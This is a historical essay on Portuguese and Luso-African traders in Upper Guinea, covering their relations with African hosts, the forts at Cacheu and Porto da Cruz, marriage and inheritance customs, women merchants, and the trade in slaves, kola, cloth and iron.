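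Havik raises a more serious objection to Brooks's model, which also applies to Rodney's. Traders born on the coast were not strangers to their neighbours and relatives there, and it would be just as odd to call them guests. Both models fit newly arrived traders much better than they fit those traders' descendants.

### Peoples who refused

Some peoples did not want resident traders. The Balanta discouraged even their African neighbours from entering their country, and Europeans widely believed that the Balanta killed every white man they caught. In the seventeenth century, the Papel of Bissau used this reputation against Portuguese traders who complained, suggesting that they might prefer to live with the Balanta or the Bijago.

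Most of the Diola near the sea did not trade with the Portuguese in Almada's time. They had once killed shipwrecked crews without trying to sell them. Later they began to exchange such captives through the Papel, whose language they could understand, and shortly before Almada wrote, they had started to sell slaves and cattle at a creek near the mouth of the Cacheu.

The Portuguese tried to take the Bijago islands by force. In 1532 King João III gave them to his brother Luís, with permission to make war on the inhabitants if they resisted and to sell them as slaves. Luís sent an expedition under Gomes Balieiro of Santiago against Roxa, the largest and most attractive island. The Bijago defeated it, and few of the attackers survived. For many years afterwards the islanders refused to trade, and they seized or killed Portuguese whose ships ran ashore. By 1550 Luís had found a buyer for his rights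 at 15,000 cruzados, although the Bijago still held the islands. Trade eventually resumed, and by the 1590s Portuguese ships were leaving men on the islands to look after their goods. Almada says these men were perfectly safe. But if a ship was wrecked there, the Bijago still took the crew prisoner and sold them back at a low price.

Rodney notes that the three peoples who were slowest to deal with Europeans also had the least developed states, especially the Diola and the Balanta. This may partly explain their slowness, since a trader would have struggled to get protection where no one person could promise it. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Mark also counts the Banhun and Papel among the largely stateless societies of this coast, and both took in many traders. The Bijago had no king either, but once they wanted the trade, a noble's promise was enough to protect a trader on that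 noble's island.

Even a friendly king could not always let the traders in. The Casanga king was a good friend of the Portuguese, but peoples on the lower Casamance were at war with him and closed the mouth of the river. They attacked from canoes where the channel was narrow and captured several Portuguese ships. Almada wrote that no ship had entered for more than twenty-five years. The traders went up the Cacheu instead and reached the king from the south.

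### From Buguendo to Sarar

Many lançados lived at Buguendo, a Banhun town on a creek north of the Cacheu, because slaves, food and wax were plentiful there. By the 1570s they were complaining bitterly of their treatment. Townspeople hit them, mocked them and took their hats and swords in broad daylight. There were also serious robberies and some killings. Almada claims that no man there thought himself important until he had snatched a Portuguese hat. Members of the king's household came to town with gangs of followers, who ran ahead to announce them so that the traders could get their presents ready. Some of the household went by the names Reinaldo and Roldan, after knights in the stories of Charlemagne.

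Almada thought the Banhun of the town had become wicked from living with the Portuguese for so long that they spoke the language well. Rodney puts more weight on the rulers' growing desire for European goods, which they sought by any means they could. The visits of Reinaldo and Roldan fit Rodney's view because they look very much like tax collection.

Almada's remarks on the Gambia suggest another cause. He wrote that so many white men had settled there that Africans compared them to flies in milk, since the death of one did not stop others from coming. A host with only one trader had good reason to keep him alive and content, but he lost little by treating the man badly if several others were waiting to take his place. Almada does not say this of Buguendo, but the town was a popular market, and the same could have happened there.

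In the late 1570s the traders asked Masatamba, the Casanga king, to restrain the Banhun. He attacked Buguendo and reportedly won, but conditions did not improve enough. In 1580 Francisco de Andrade came from Santiago on the governor's orders and agreed with Masatamba that the traders should move to Sarar, a Casanga port further upriver. They named their new town St Philip's, after Philip II of Spain, who had just taken the Portuguese throne.

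Masatamba was an unusually congenial host. He sat in a high chair at a table with a cloth, had his food cooked in the Portuguese style, and dined with any white men at court, though never with his own brothers or sons. Almada says that owners soon recovered property lost in his country, provided the king chose to return it. But Sarar lay among swamps and the settlement did not do well, and the centre of the trade moved again, to the Papel town of Cacheu on the opposite bank.

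The traders still lived under African rule after moving to Sarar. They had used one king against another and then settled under the one they preferred. This was the best remedy available to them, and it required no walls or guns, but it worked only while some other ruler on the river wanted them.

### Guns first, then houses

Less than three years after leaving Buguendo, the traders at Guinala fell out with the Biafada, who had been among their oldest friends on the coast. They moved out of the nobles' households and settled together around a small fort nearby, at a place they called Porto da Cruz.

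At Cacheu the Portuguese lived in the Papel town under their hosts' protection and complained of thefts and killings, as they had at Buguendo. In 1589, by Rodney's dating, they decided to build a stronghold. Manuel Lopes Cardoso, from Santiago, asked the Papel king, Chapala, for permission to put up a fort by the river, saying it would stop enemies from capturing ships in the king's port. The request was reasonable, since the English and French did take ships there, and Chapala agreed. When the fort was finished and the guns were inside, Cardoso explained that the men who looked after the guns would need somewhere to live. Chapala allowed that too. The traders built their houses, and all of them moved there from the Papel town.

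Almada tells this story with some admiration for Cardoso, but admits that the Papel had been tricked. The Papel secretly gathered an army. The night before the attack, two Papel women slipped into the Portuguese settlement and warned the traders. Almada does not say why, but he calls the women "more civilised", which suggests that they already had close ties with the traders. He says that about ten thousand men attacked the next day. The fighting lasted three days and killed many Papel, but no one on the Portuguese side. The Papel then withdrew, and a few days later they came back and asked to renew the old friendship.

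Almada dates the attack to 1590, while Rodney puts the war in 1591. The figure of ten thousand is probably a guess, and a defence without a single death seems implausible, but nobody seems to doubt that the traders won. Afterwards some of the traders went back to live in African villages, and some of the Papel moved inside the stockade. Almada reports that the two peoples got on well now that each had its own town. Chapala sometimes came to mass, where he knelt and beat his breast with the rest, and he rebuked any white man who talked during the service.

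### Life behind the walls

Almada was much less pleased with Porto da Cruz. When the traders had lived in separate households, he wrote, they got more business and did not bid against one another. Now that they all lived around the fort, a slave cost what three or four had cost before. The traders met hostility when they left the settlement, and a quarrel between their servants and the Biafada could end in deaths. The Biafada told them they were in the country by force. Almada wrote that the Biafada had killed more white men in the few years since the traders built the fort than ever before.

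Rodney quotes a version of this passage to show what the traders brought on themselves by leaving their hosts. He has good support on the violence, because Almada wanted the crown to found a proper settlement on the Rio Grande, and his statement that the Portuguese had been safer in African houses is easier to believe since it did not help his case. But Rodney omits Almada's second cause for the rise in prices, which was that more ships and people were coming from the islands with more goods, so the goods lost value and slaves became more expensive. Almada does not say how much of the rise was due to each cause. Prices would probably have gone up even if every trader had stayed with his host.

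The fort did help traders who fell ill elsewhere on the river. They could keep their goods from the local king by going to Porto da Cruz or having their friends take them there. The Biafada responded by putting a guard on a sick man's property before he could move it.

Early in the seventeenth century the Bijago stepped up their raids on the Rio Grande. The Portuguese used their guns to defend the Biafada as well as themselves, but eventually both had to leave the shore. In 1607 the rulers of Guinala, Biguba and Bisegue wrote to the king of Portugal. Bamala, the Biafada ruler of Guinala, explained that the Portuguese had left in his predecessor's time and that he had now made it possible for them to return. He evidently still thought the traders worth having, even after some twenty years of quarrels about the fort.

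The settlement at Cacheu lasted, but the demands on the traders continued. According to Manuel Álvares, the Papel nobles invented new chais after the war so that they could fine the traders. His fellow Jesuit Barreira wrote that when the king of Mata, who controlled Cacheu, wanted money, he sent a noble with a large retinue. The noble treated the Portuguese as if they were his slaves. They did not dare to refuse him, and the more they gave, the more he asked for.

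These complaints call for some caution. Álvares had spent only weeks on the northern rivers, and Rodney thinks the traders greatly exaggerated, given how small the sums were. The complaints also date from more than a decade after Almada's cheerful account, so relations may have been good after the peace and then got worse.

### Did they lack force?

Rodney concludes that the lançados tried to take sovereignty from the Africans and failed because they lacked the force to keep their independence. The attempt is clear at Cacheu, where Cardoso hid his purpose from Chapala, but less clear at Guinala. Rodney treats the French threat there as a pretext, but Almada, who was willing to describe the trick at Cacheu, says simply that the French used to attack the ships.

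The traders were certainly weak. They had paid for both forts themselves, without help from the king, and they could not hold Porto da Cruz. But the Bijago drove them out, not the Biafada, whose authority the traders had rejected. Rodney answers that the traders could not have maintained the fort anyway and cites Cacheu as proof, but they won the only known battle there.

The Portuguese in the stockade at Cacheu could not live on what they had inside the walls, and even their water came from a spring outside. More soldiers could have guarded the path to the spring, but they could not have made anyone bring slaves, wax or rice to the gate. Fifty years after the stockade was built, the crown's captains at Cacheu were still paying the neighbouring Papel rulers.

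Later British ventures also failed when they ignored local rulers. According to Havik, disease and Bijago attacks ruined a British colony on Bolama, near the mouth of the Rio Grande, in the 1790s, and the Temne destroyed another in Sierra Leone in 1789. The British gained a lasting foothold in Sierra Leone only when later expeditions negotiated for land. Rodney is right that the lançados failed to become independent, but a lack of force only partly explains why. They had settled to trade with their neighbours and could not do so without their consent.

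Most of the traders at Cacheu may never have wanted sovereignty, only to keep their hats, their lives and their dead partners' goods, and to go on paying a reasonable rent. If so, Cacheu was a partial success. Showing this would require evidence that the residents paid less after the war than before it, or at least knew in advance what they would owe. It would also help to know whether a dead man's goods went to his heirs because of the stockade, or because the Cacheu river had always been an exception to the rule.

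According to Almada, the traders had no working law of their own inside the walls of Cacheu and Porto da Cruz. Neither settlement had judges. In one version of his text, he writes that might was right at Cacheu. Powerful men also did as they liked at Porto da Cruz. He asked the king to send a court to each place, because the traders had moved out of reach of their hosts' justice and had nothing to replace it.

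## Marriage, households and children

After the traders moved from the Papel town into the stockade at Cacheu, many still had relatives among the surrounding peoples. These ties mattered because a king's protection could lapse when he died, but a wife's brothers and uncles remained a trader's in-laws under the next king. Marriage also gave him children, who might belong to the country in a way he never could.

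### Marrying into a host's family

A Sapi chief could make a newcomer his in-law by giving him a wife from his own household. In the trading towns, some men lived with free women who already had homes there, and others lived with women they had bought. Havik found that the tangomãos built their trading networks through marriage and cohabitation with ruling families, which controlled the supply of goods and people.

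A trader who married locally still had the obligations of a stranger. He paid his hosts and relatives a toll, called *daxa*, on every transaction and every crossing of their territory. He also had to receive and serve them whenever they wished, so a man with more in-laws had more visitors to feed. It is uncertain whether a husband who deserted or deceived his wife faced a fixed penalty, such as the loss of his goods. Even without one, he had good reason not to offend her family, who could refuse him food, guides and credit.

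In return he gained a wife with local connections that he lacked. In History News Network's *The Women Who Ran Senegambia* (2025), an extract from his book on Cacheu, the historian Toby Green argues that the women of the town had much greater reach than the men who arrived by sea. The rulers who traded there might speak Mandinka, Papel or Banhun. A woman who knew these languages could deal with them directly, and her mother's relatives could introduce her. She also knew the local healers, which mattered in a port without European doctors.

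The family of a trader's local wife gained a resident supplier of cloth, iron and drink, and access to these goods raised a host's standing among his own people. Her relatives profited from a long marriage, and because a dead trader's goods often went to his local widow, they did not necessarily lose if the marriage was short.

Some rulers used the language of kinship without any marriage. Almada's *Tratado breve dos rios de Guiné do Cabo-Verde* reports that the people of Borçalo, north of the Gambia, called their king "father of the whites". One of these kings, on his deathbed, asked the cousin who would succeed him to treat "my whites" well, and warned that he would otherwise return from the dead to call him to account. The cousin treated them even better than he had. Almada was not sure whether the cousin did so from fear of the dead king's return or because the kings of that country were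 simply like that. Such a promise protected a trader but did not give him in-laws or his children a family.

### Consent and slavery

We know very little about what the women wanted. Men wrote all the documents, as Havik points out, and even when women testified to the Inquisition, male scribes took down their words. We can infer something about a chief's wishes from his gift of a wife, but nothing about the woman's.

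Green thinks free women in Cacheu and Farim chose their partners as they liked. His evidence for Cacheu is fairly good. Several witnesses in the 1660s described the vicar's visits to his pregnant partner, Catalina, who lived in the house of Isabel Lopes, a single black woman. A woman who lived with other women, in a house none of her lovers owned, could probably turn a man away.

The evidence for Farim is weaker. It comes from the trial of Luis Rodrigues, a Cape Verdean priest accused of soliciting women in the confessional. A witness complained that he went about drunk with his shirt half undone and held dances at his house for Christian and pagan women. Green takes the dances as a sign of the women's social freedom. That may be right, but Rodrigues was on trial for abusing his power over women and the witness was describing his sins, so we cannot tell which guests felt free to refuse.

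None of this applies to the enslaved women in traders' households. Havik writes that Atlantic traders mostly regarded African women as goods, and took them in as slaves and concubines. An enslaved woman had usually lost the kind of connections that made a free wife valuable to a trader. That loss could also appeal to him, because a woman sold far from home had no brothers nearby to make demands on him or claim her children. He therefore had more control over her and them.

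Some of these children did well. João Pereira Barreto, who commanded the Portuguese posts at Ziguinchor and Cacheu in the early nineteenth century, was the son of a Cape Verdean priest and an enslaved woman from the mainland, possibly a Diola. His career shows that an enslaved woman's son could rise if his father's family supported him, but not how his mother came to live with a priest.

### Whose children were they?

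A people is matrilineal if children belong to their mother's family group, and patrilineal if they belong to their father's. In a matrilineal group, a man's heirs are usually his sister's children rather than his own.

Almada heard a story about why kingdoms among the Wolof of Senegambia passed to the sons of the king's sisters. A king had leprosy, and a Muslim holy man told him that he could recover only by bathing in the blood of two of his sons. The king asked his two principal wives, who refused. His two sisters then offered a son each. After bathing in their blood, the king recovered and began to wonder whether his wives had refused because the boys were not his. He called his nobles together, and they decided that sisters' sons should inherit in future because their kinship to the king was certain. Almada says that the Mandinga and the Barbacins, south of the Wolof, followed the same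 law. The new king also took over his uncle's house and wives.

The reasoning behind the rule in this legend is that a man can be surer of his sister's children than of his wife's. But the legend is about kings, so it cannot show how ordinary families inherited, and rulers did not always follow the rule. The Budumel, a governor who had seized most of the Wolof lands, founded a line in which the king made his own son a ruler during his lifetime.

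The Papel and the Banhun of the Cacheu river were both matrilineal. The son of a Portuguese trader and a free Papel woman therefore belonged to his mother's family and could look to her brothers for protection and an inheritance. His father's foreign birth did not count against him. If his mother had come from a patrilineal people, he would have belonged to his father's family, which was in Portugal or on Santiago. His mother's brothers might still have been kind to him, but he would have had no kin group of his own in the town where he was born.

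In *Integrating Strangers*, a study of the Sherbro of coastal Sierra Leone, Ménard found much the same contrast. The Sherbro count the child of a local woman and a foreign man as a member of the mother's group. Initiation into the Poro, a men's society, then puts a boy under his maternal uncles' authority and gives him a place in local politics. Among strongly patrilineal neighbours, the children of stranger men struggle to become full members. Ménard relies mainly on recent fieldwork, but she thinks the Sherbro were absorbing strangers quickly in this way before colonial rule.

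Cacheu and Bissau, two of the main "Portuguese" towns, both stood on the land of the matrilineal Papel, where traders' children might have been expected to be absorbed fastest. Havik suggests that they kept a separate identity because the merchant families counted relatives on both sides, so a child could use the mother's family to reach African suppliers and the father's name to deal with ships. The mother's people had no need to make the child give up that name, since membership came through her anyway. The evidence is also lopsided, because a trader's son who lived simply as a Papel farmer would not appear in it.

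Membership mattered most for land, because relatives of the families with ancestral rights could claim property and positions that strangers could not. Rosa de Carvalho Alvarenga, a trader of the early nineteenth century, had a rice plantation on a creek between the Cacheu and the Casamance, the first of its kind in the region. She had presumably bought the land from the Banhun. Her father's family came from Cape Verde, but she had ties to the Banhun and the Diola through the female line. Several writers praised the plantation, though none seems to have gone there. *Gender, land, and trade*, an article on Portuguese Guinea, discusses women's control of land through kinship and marriage into the early twentieth century.

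### The second generation

Very few Portuguese women went to the mainland. The vicar of Cacheu mentioned white women who headed households there in the 1660s, but people in the town used the word "white" loosely. The men who arrived often died young, and at one point in the late 1720s the town had only six registered residents. Children with two European parents could not sustain such a community, so unless new men kept coming, it depended on people whose mothers had been born on the coast and had taught them to speak.

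Ambrósio Gomes was born at Cacheu in 1621. His mother, Teodósia Gomes, was a baptised Bijago woman who never married, and his father may have been Manuel Gomes da Costa, a Lisbon man who traded in slaves in the Bijago islands. Through his father's connections, Ambrósio spent part of his childhood with a family of Jewish origin in Arraiolos, in southern Portugal. He later returned to Cacheu and became its captain. A French writer did not consider him Portuguese, and described him and his son Lourenço as black, but civilised and respected in their country.

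By Ambrósio Gomes's time, many marriages joined two people born in the region. His marriage to Bibiana Vaz, who later led the revolt at Cacheu, allied two of the town's most powerful merchant clans. In his review of Brooks's *Eurafricans in Western Africa*, Havik objects that Brooks defines Luso-Africans as the children of Portuguese traders and African women, which leaves out such couples. The objection is important because a community that married within itself no longer needed a new Portuguese father in each generation.

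Inheritance was harder to settle because a family could appeal to more than one set of rules. Lourenço, Ambrósio Gomes's son by an earlier marriage, expected a share of his father's estate under Portuguese law. He complained to the king in 1682 that his stepmother had taken possession of everything as "head of the household", would not allow an inventory, and was using up the estate. He never got his share, despite support from Lisbon.

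Havik considers this a case of property passing by matrilineal custom, but that is doubtful, because under strict matrilineal rules the dead man's goods should have gone to his mother's relatives, who were Bijago, and not to his wife. "Head of the household" was itself a term from Portuguese law for the person who held an estate until the heirs divided it. The result fits the coastal custom that favoured a local widow, but Lourenço's explanation may be enough to account for it. He wrote that nobody could enforce justice in those parts without power, and that his stepmother had made herself powerful by giving presents.

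Papel custom and Portuguese law could also lead to the same result. Rosa de Carvalho Alvarenga's son, Honório Pereira Barreto, governed the Portuguese settlements in the nineteenth century and seems never to have married. He left at least five sons, who in 1871 were working as clerks and owned no property. The authorities recognised only his sister's children as his legal heirs. This was consistent with Papel custom, but the reason was probably that Portuguese law treated the sons as illegitimate.

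### João Ferreira, called Ganagoga

João Ferreira, the New Christian whom Africans called Ganagoga, married into a ruling family far from the sea. According to Almada, a powerful African known as the Duke of Casão, who lived at a port sixty leagues up the Gambia, sent Ferreira inland with some of his own people to the court of the Grand Fulo, the king of the Fula. Ferreira married there and had a daughter. When he wanted to return to the seaports, the king let him take "her" with him. The Portuguese pronoun could refer to either his wife or his daughter.

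Later accounts disagree about whether Ferreira's wife was the king's daughter or his sister, but Almada calls her *huma filha sua*, "a daughter of his", and then calls the king Ferreira's father-in-law. The difference matters because, where thrones passed through sisters, the son of a king's sister could have become king, but a daughter's son could not. Almada does not name the Fula among the peoples who followed that rule, so even a marriage to the king's sister might not have put Ferreira's children in line for the throne.

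Almada wrote about Ferreira in the present tense in 1594, which suggests that Ferreira was still alive and trading. Ferreira sent large amounts of ivory to the Senegal river, where boats collected it for English and French ships anchored near Cape Verde. Almada uses the story to show how the lançados helped Portugal's enemies. He therefore had some reason to exaggerate Ferreira's reach, but no reason to invent a royal marriage for him.

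Ferreira may also have been well informed. A manuscript of the treatise in Lisbon ends with an unfinished note about the lack of written history among Africans. The note breaks off mid-word after mentioning "a certain Fr.a", a New Christian from Crato and a man of much experience, who is almost certainly Ferreira. Its writer may have been about to name him as someone who knew the history of the interior, though that is only a guess.

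Other parts of Ferreira's story rest on weaker evidence. *Ganagoga*, an encyclopedia article, states that he converted to Islam at the Fula court. Almada does not mention this when he describes the marriage, and he probably would have if he had heard of it, since he complains in the same work about African kings who had become strict Muslims. The article also repeats a story that Ferreira led a band of lançados to conquer the goldfields of Bambuk, where the local people eventually massacred them. This story comes from oral testimony that the historian Avelino Teixeira da Mota collected centuries later. Teixeira da Mota himself deduced that Ferreira was the leader, and he gave no physical evidence for it.

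The well-attested facts are that Ferreira had an African patron, a royal father-in-law and enough languages to travel anywhere in the interior, but still wanted to go back to the ports where the ships came. Marriage had opened the interior to him, but Ferreira had to ask before he could take his wife and daughter with him, because it had also given the king a say in where they lived.

### Women who ran trading houses

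Some women used the trade to become merchants themselves. People on the coast called such a woman *nhara*, a Creole form of the Portuguese *senhora*, "lady". According to Havik, Brooks found that nharas had the most freedom south of the Gambia, among peoples without strong rulers, and less among the Wolof and Mandinga, whose societies were more rigidly divided by rank. This was only a tendency; in the early seventeenth century, for example, a trader recorded offering a flagon of wine to the queen of Casão, on the Gambia.

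Most women traders worked on a small scale. Green found some of them in the account books of two Cacheu merchants. In 1619, a woman named Guiomar bought wax and wine. Domingas Lopes bought two measures of kola nuts, as well as chickpeas, handkerchiefs and cloth from Rouen. They used some of these goods at home and probably sold the rest to neighbours. Women also spun cotton for the weavers and sold goods on credit to men who were about to travel. Servants traded too, such as Maria Rodrigues, who worked for António Vaz and bought raw cotton on her own account in 1614.

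Many of these women lived in Vila Quente, a district of Cacheu where women headed the households. They responded to theft by threatening to make offerings at a shrine. When someone stole from Genebra Lopes, a single woman, she bought palm wine and chickens and shouted in the street that she was going to offer them there. A boatswain testified that he had often heard her. Everyone understood that something bad would happen to the thief unless the goods were returned. This threat must have been useful because the town had so little law.

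The richest women sent their own ships from the Gambia to Sierra Leone. Men crewed these ships and were away for long periods, while the women stayed in town and kept the business going. Green thinks older women with established businesses often married younger men who had just arrived. This makes sense, since the men needed the women's contacts, but his evidence is mainly the marriage of Crispina Peres, whom the Inquisition arrested in 1665, and a weary remark by her husband.

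Havik observes that the women who became famous were all free, headed their own households, and had no husband to answer to. Widowhood helped women reach this position. In many African societies a widow passed to her husband's heir, as the kings' wives did in Almada's account. A widow in the trading towns could refuse this and either choose another partner or stay single and found her own family line. She also kept the contacts she and her husband had built. But a woman's wealth earned her enemies, whether she was widowed or married. Bibiana Vaz, a widow, and Crispina Peres, whose husband was bedridden, were both arrested.

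Rosa de Carvalho Alvarenga dealt more successfully with the authorities. At the end of the 1820s, after the death of her husband, João Pereira Barreto, she asked Lisbon for custody of their two children. Residents of Cacheu testified that she was an able businesswoman. She gave up the privileges that Portuguese law allowed a widow and pledged all her property as security for managing the children's estate. She received custody, at first provisionally. She used Portuguese law to keep the family business together and relied on her African relatives for its supplies.

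Guineans remembered these women long afterwards. The preface to *Nha Bijagó*, a book about Leopoldina Ferreira, calls her one of the last great *sinharas* of Guinea and traces the line back to Bibiana Vaz. Such lists include only successful women. There must have been many more women like Guiomar, who appear only once, in an account book, than women who owned ships.

### Grumetes and other dependants

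A big trading household included many people besides the trader's relatives. When João Pereira Barreto went to Cape Verde for his health, he took his wife and a "family" of three hundred people, most of them slaves and servants. A trader could do very little without such people. Grumetes built and sailed his boats, carried messages and took goods upriver, often to towns where they, unlike him, had relatives.

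Many grumetes belonged to communities of baptised Africans, called *kriston*, who lived in and around the trading towns. Havik considers these communities the real core of the settlements. The kriston included domestic slaves, free craftsmen and traders, and they had their own government under "judges of the people". Their first language was the Creole of Guinea, but most also spoke the language of an African people they were related to. For example, a kriston at Cacheu might have Papel ancestors, while one at Ziguinchor could usually claim Banhun relatives.

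Families also sent children to live in other households for a time, a practice the kriston called *kriason*, "upbringing". It strengthened ties between traders and their neighbours and clients, and it must have given many children a second language and more people to turn to for help. A trader without a suitable son could also bring up a promising assistant this way.

Describing these households as families can make them sound kinder than they were. In 1694 officials accused Francisco Vaz de França, a cousin of Bibiana Vaz, of brutally killing some of his own slaves on the Nunez river, and ordered an inquiry. The officials had other reasons to dislike him, so the charge may not be true. But a slave in such a household had few people to turn to, unless he could escape to an African ruler who would keep him.

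A shared surname did not always mean a blood relationship, either. Gaspar Vaz, whom Donelha met at Casão, had been the slave of a tailor named Francisco Vaz. Some slaves took their owner's name and later traded for themselves, while others spent their lives in the household or went to the Americas in its ships. Rosa de Carvalho Alvarenga and her son were still exporting slaves in the 1830s. At the first slave census, in 1857, the family's trading house owned 147 people, 77 of them women.

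## Trade and the continuing need for overseas goods

The lançados could often do without Portuguese law and protection because their hosts provided substitutes. But they still needed goods from overseas, because a trader without them was of little more use to a host than the African merchants who already visited him.

### Collecting a cargo

Boats on the rivers moved with the tide and anchored when it failed, so people on the coast measured distances in tides. On the Geba the tide came in as three powerful waves, an hour apart, and then ebbed for nine hours. Rodney found that there were trading settlements near the mouths of most rivers and at the furthest points boats could reach. Farim was more than 100 miles up the Cacheu, Geba about 70 miles up its river, and Cantor some 250 miles up the Gambia. All three were in Mandinga country, where the traders could meet merchants from the interior.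 The traders bought captives, ivory, wax and hides there and took them downriver to the ships.

Almada claimed that without the lançados the ships would have received only goods produced on the coast. Rodney thinks this goes too far, and African merchants had brought goods to the coast before the lançados arrived. But a captain wanted a full cargo quickly, and a resident trader could spend months putting one together. Donelha once found twenty vessels at Guinala. Eight belonged to Cape Verdean traders and ten to tangomãos, and only the other two were large ships licensed to carry slaves to Spanish America.

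Prices in Europe partly determined what the traders collected. In 1523 the chief merchant of the Casa da Mina, the royal office for West African trade, reported that ivory was selling badly and told his traders to get "pieces", meaning enslaved people, instead. Mark notes that in 1582 Francisco de Andrade listed ivory at every place between the Gambia and Sierra Leone where he also listed slaves, so a trader could easily switch from one to the other.

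### What the coast provided

The lançados built most of their own boats. A plant in Sierra Leone yielded fibre for rope and caulking, and the *cabopa* tree gave planks that worms did not attack. Donelha got the timber for his vessel from Balola, in Biafada country, and Lemos Coelho got his from the island of Bolama. Early in the seventeenth century, many people in Cacheu were boatbuilders, mostly grumetes who had learned the trade there. Rodney contrasts this with the English Royal African Company, whose agents kept writing to London for sloops and launches that were slow to arrive.

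The traders bought European boats when they could. In 1582 lançados in Sierra Leone offered the English captain Edward Fenton 600 bushels of rice and 400 pounds of ivory for a small three-masted vessel. In 1622 the governor of Cape Verde reported that the traders mainly wanted iron and launches from the French.

The traders also had to buy food on the coast. They could buy a hen or a gallon of palm wine for three strings of small beads. An eighteenth-century captain of Cacheu warned Lisbon that without beads and iron his soldiers could not even get food from the Papel. A resident trader was better placed than those soldiers because he could also offer salt, cloth or kola.

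Kola was the traders' best chance of making a living without Europe. The trees grew most thickly in Sierra Leone, between the Rokelle and Scarcies rivers, and the Portuguese failed to grow them further north, where Muslims in particular prized the nuts. In the mid-seventeenth century, twelve to eighteen ships left Farim each year to fetch kola. The Temne and Bullom gathered the nuts, checked them for insects and sealed them in long baskets under broad leaves. The crews opened the baskets three times on the way north and threw out any nuts with larvae. Rodney puts the yearly total at more than 100,000 barrels of 5,000 nuts each, but it is hard to believe that small coastal ships carried over 500 million nuts a year.

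At Buje, on the Casamance, the Portuguese exchanged kola for ivory, wax and slaves. A trader could therefore acquire a cargo for Europe without trading European goods for it. He could presumably have lived by the kola trade even if no ship had come for that cargo, but African sailors had traded kola before him, and he would have had no obvious advantage over them.

### Cloth, iron and wine

The cloth that sold best on the coast came by sea from the Cape Verde Islands rather than from Europe. Early in the sixteenth century, the islanders took raw cotton to the Casamance and exchanged it for finished cloth. By the end of the century, they had stopped exporting the cotton and had African slaves weave it on the islands, using narrow looms like those on the mainland. The weavers sewed at least six strips together to make one cloth. The Papel, Diola and Bullom were particularly keen customers.

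Other Europeans also had to buy Cape Verde cloth if they wanted to trade where people demanded it. In the 1680s Lisbon tried to stop the islanders from selling it to foreigners, but they protested and kept selling. The islanders and many lançados kept their accounts in units of a large blue cloth called a *barafula*. The settlers' main overseas supplier of cloth was a colony worked by slaves, many of whom had come from the same coast.

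Iron was scarce on much of the coast, and before the Portuguese came, people there obtained it from the Senegambian interior and from the Futa Jallon, the highlands behind the coast. The lançados began by joining this trade. They took slaves north to the Wolof, exchanged them for iron, and sold the iron further south for a larger number of slaves. The extra captives went to Spanish America.

Later the traders came to rely on European iron, which Portugal could not supply. In 1642 the Overseas Council advised the king to ban iron exports to Guinea because Portugal needed the iron for its own defence. By then the English and Dutch had been bringing iron for decades. In 1683 an English agent estimated that the Cacheu market could take 10,000 bars a year, or about 122 tons. Imported iron never replaced local iron inland, where smelting continued to the end of the eighteenth century. The coastal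 peoples, whose rulers hosted the traders, depended on imports most.

Wine was important out of proportion to the quantity traded. Almada wrote that the residents of the Gambia would die without the wine that Spanish and Portuguese ships brought. In 1617 the factor at Cacheu kept seven pipes (large casks) of wine just for entertaining African guests, and had recently sent a ship to the Canaries for more. He argued that wine worked better than force. Firearms, by contrast, played little part in the trade until well into the seventeenth century.

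These goods could not easily replace one another because African sellers usually expected a particular combination. In 1750 the English slave trader John Newton lost the chance to buy ten people because he had no beer or cider. William Finch found in Sierra Leone in 1607 that beads and bells alone would buy only food. *"Guinea Rods" and "Voyage Iron"* (Evans 2015) makes the same point from the invoices of slave ships, which ran to many pages and listed few cheap goods. Merchants in Europe took great care to find goods that would sell, and a lançado with his own boat and plenty of kola still needed someone to do this for him.

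### New partners overseas

The lançados' overseas trading partners did not have to be Portuguese. By the second half of the sixteenth century, Rodney writes, competition from the French, English and Dutch had reduced the Portuguese in Senegambia to acting as their rivals' agents. Further south, Spanish ships were the main outlet for slaves while one king ruled both Spain and Portugal. According to Rodney's article *Portuguese attempts at Monopoly on the Upper Guinea Coast, 1580–1650* (1965), the lançados and African chiefs helped these ships avoid paying duty at Santiago.

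Even the holder of the royal lease may have taken part in the evasion. The Lisbon Inquisition accused João Soeiro, who held the lease from 1608 to 1614, of illegally trading 2,000 captives a year, many of them supposedly through relatives in Amsterdam. Mark warns that the Inquisition may have made Soeiro, a New Christian, a scapegoat for a fall in trade. But the charge was plausible, because the ports dealt freely with foreign ships.

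The English records show most clearly how the traders depended on ships. In February 1683 John Castle, the Royal African Company's agent on the Gambia, agreed to buy twenty tons of ivory and wax from the leading merchants of Cacheu. The merchants were among the richest people on the coast, but they had run out of trade goods and expected no more until July, so Castle lent them enough goods to buy ten tons of wax.

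The foreigners depended on the residents too, and resented it. Castle's predecessor, Thomas Thurlow, complained in 1678 that the company paid the Luso-African brokers far more than it would have paid their African suppliers. He wanted to send a sixty-ton vessel directly to the rivers, which he thought would halve the cost. He also advised giving the brokers only small quantities of goods, so that they would never build up capital and deal with the company's competitors. In Sierra Leone another agent, Edmund Pierce, proposed replacing them with forty or fifty English-speaking black people from the West Indies. Nobody acted on Pierce's idea, and Castle's bargain, five years after Thurlow's complaint, suggests that Thurlow's proposals had not worked.

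Competition between buyers gave the brokers some protection, since they needed ships but could usually do without those of any particular nation. The company paid 30 bars (a unit of account based on the value of an iron bar) for a slave on the Gambia, while Thurlow reported that the Spanish were paying up to 80 further south.

### A bar of iron from Lisbon to Geba

Towards the end of the eighteenth century Bernardino de Andrade, who had spent many years in the region, listed the prices of trade goods at three places. By Rodney's conversion, a bar of iron weighing about 27 pounds cost 6s 3d in Lisbon, 11s 3d on the island of Bissau and 22s 6d inland at Geba. The Lisbon figure seems to be a slip, because Andrade's price of 1,200 reis comes to 6s 9d at the exchange rate Rodney uses, 4,800 reis to 27 shillings.

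A broker who received the bar at Bissau for 11s 3d and passed it on at Geba for 22s 6d therefore had a gross margin of 11s 3d. At the corrected Lisbon price, the original cost of the iron made up 30 per cent of the Geba price, the sea voyage 20 per cent and the journey upriver the remaining half. This helps to explain why Thurlow was so eager to send his own boat.

But the margin also had to cover the boat, the crew and their food, and tolls and presents along the way. The broker lost money when customers failed to pay, goods spoiled or a boat sank, and he might owe interest on credit from the ship. Rodney recognises that the increase covered distribution as well as profit, but Andrade's list does not separate the two.

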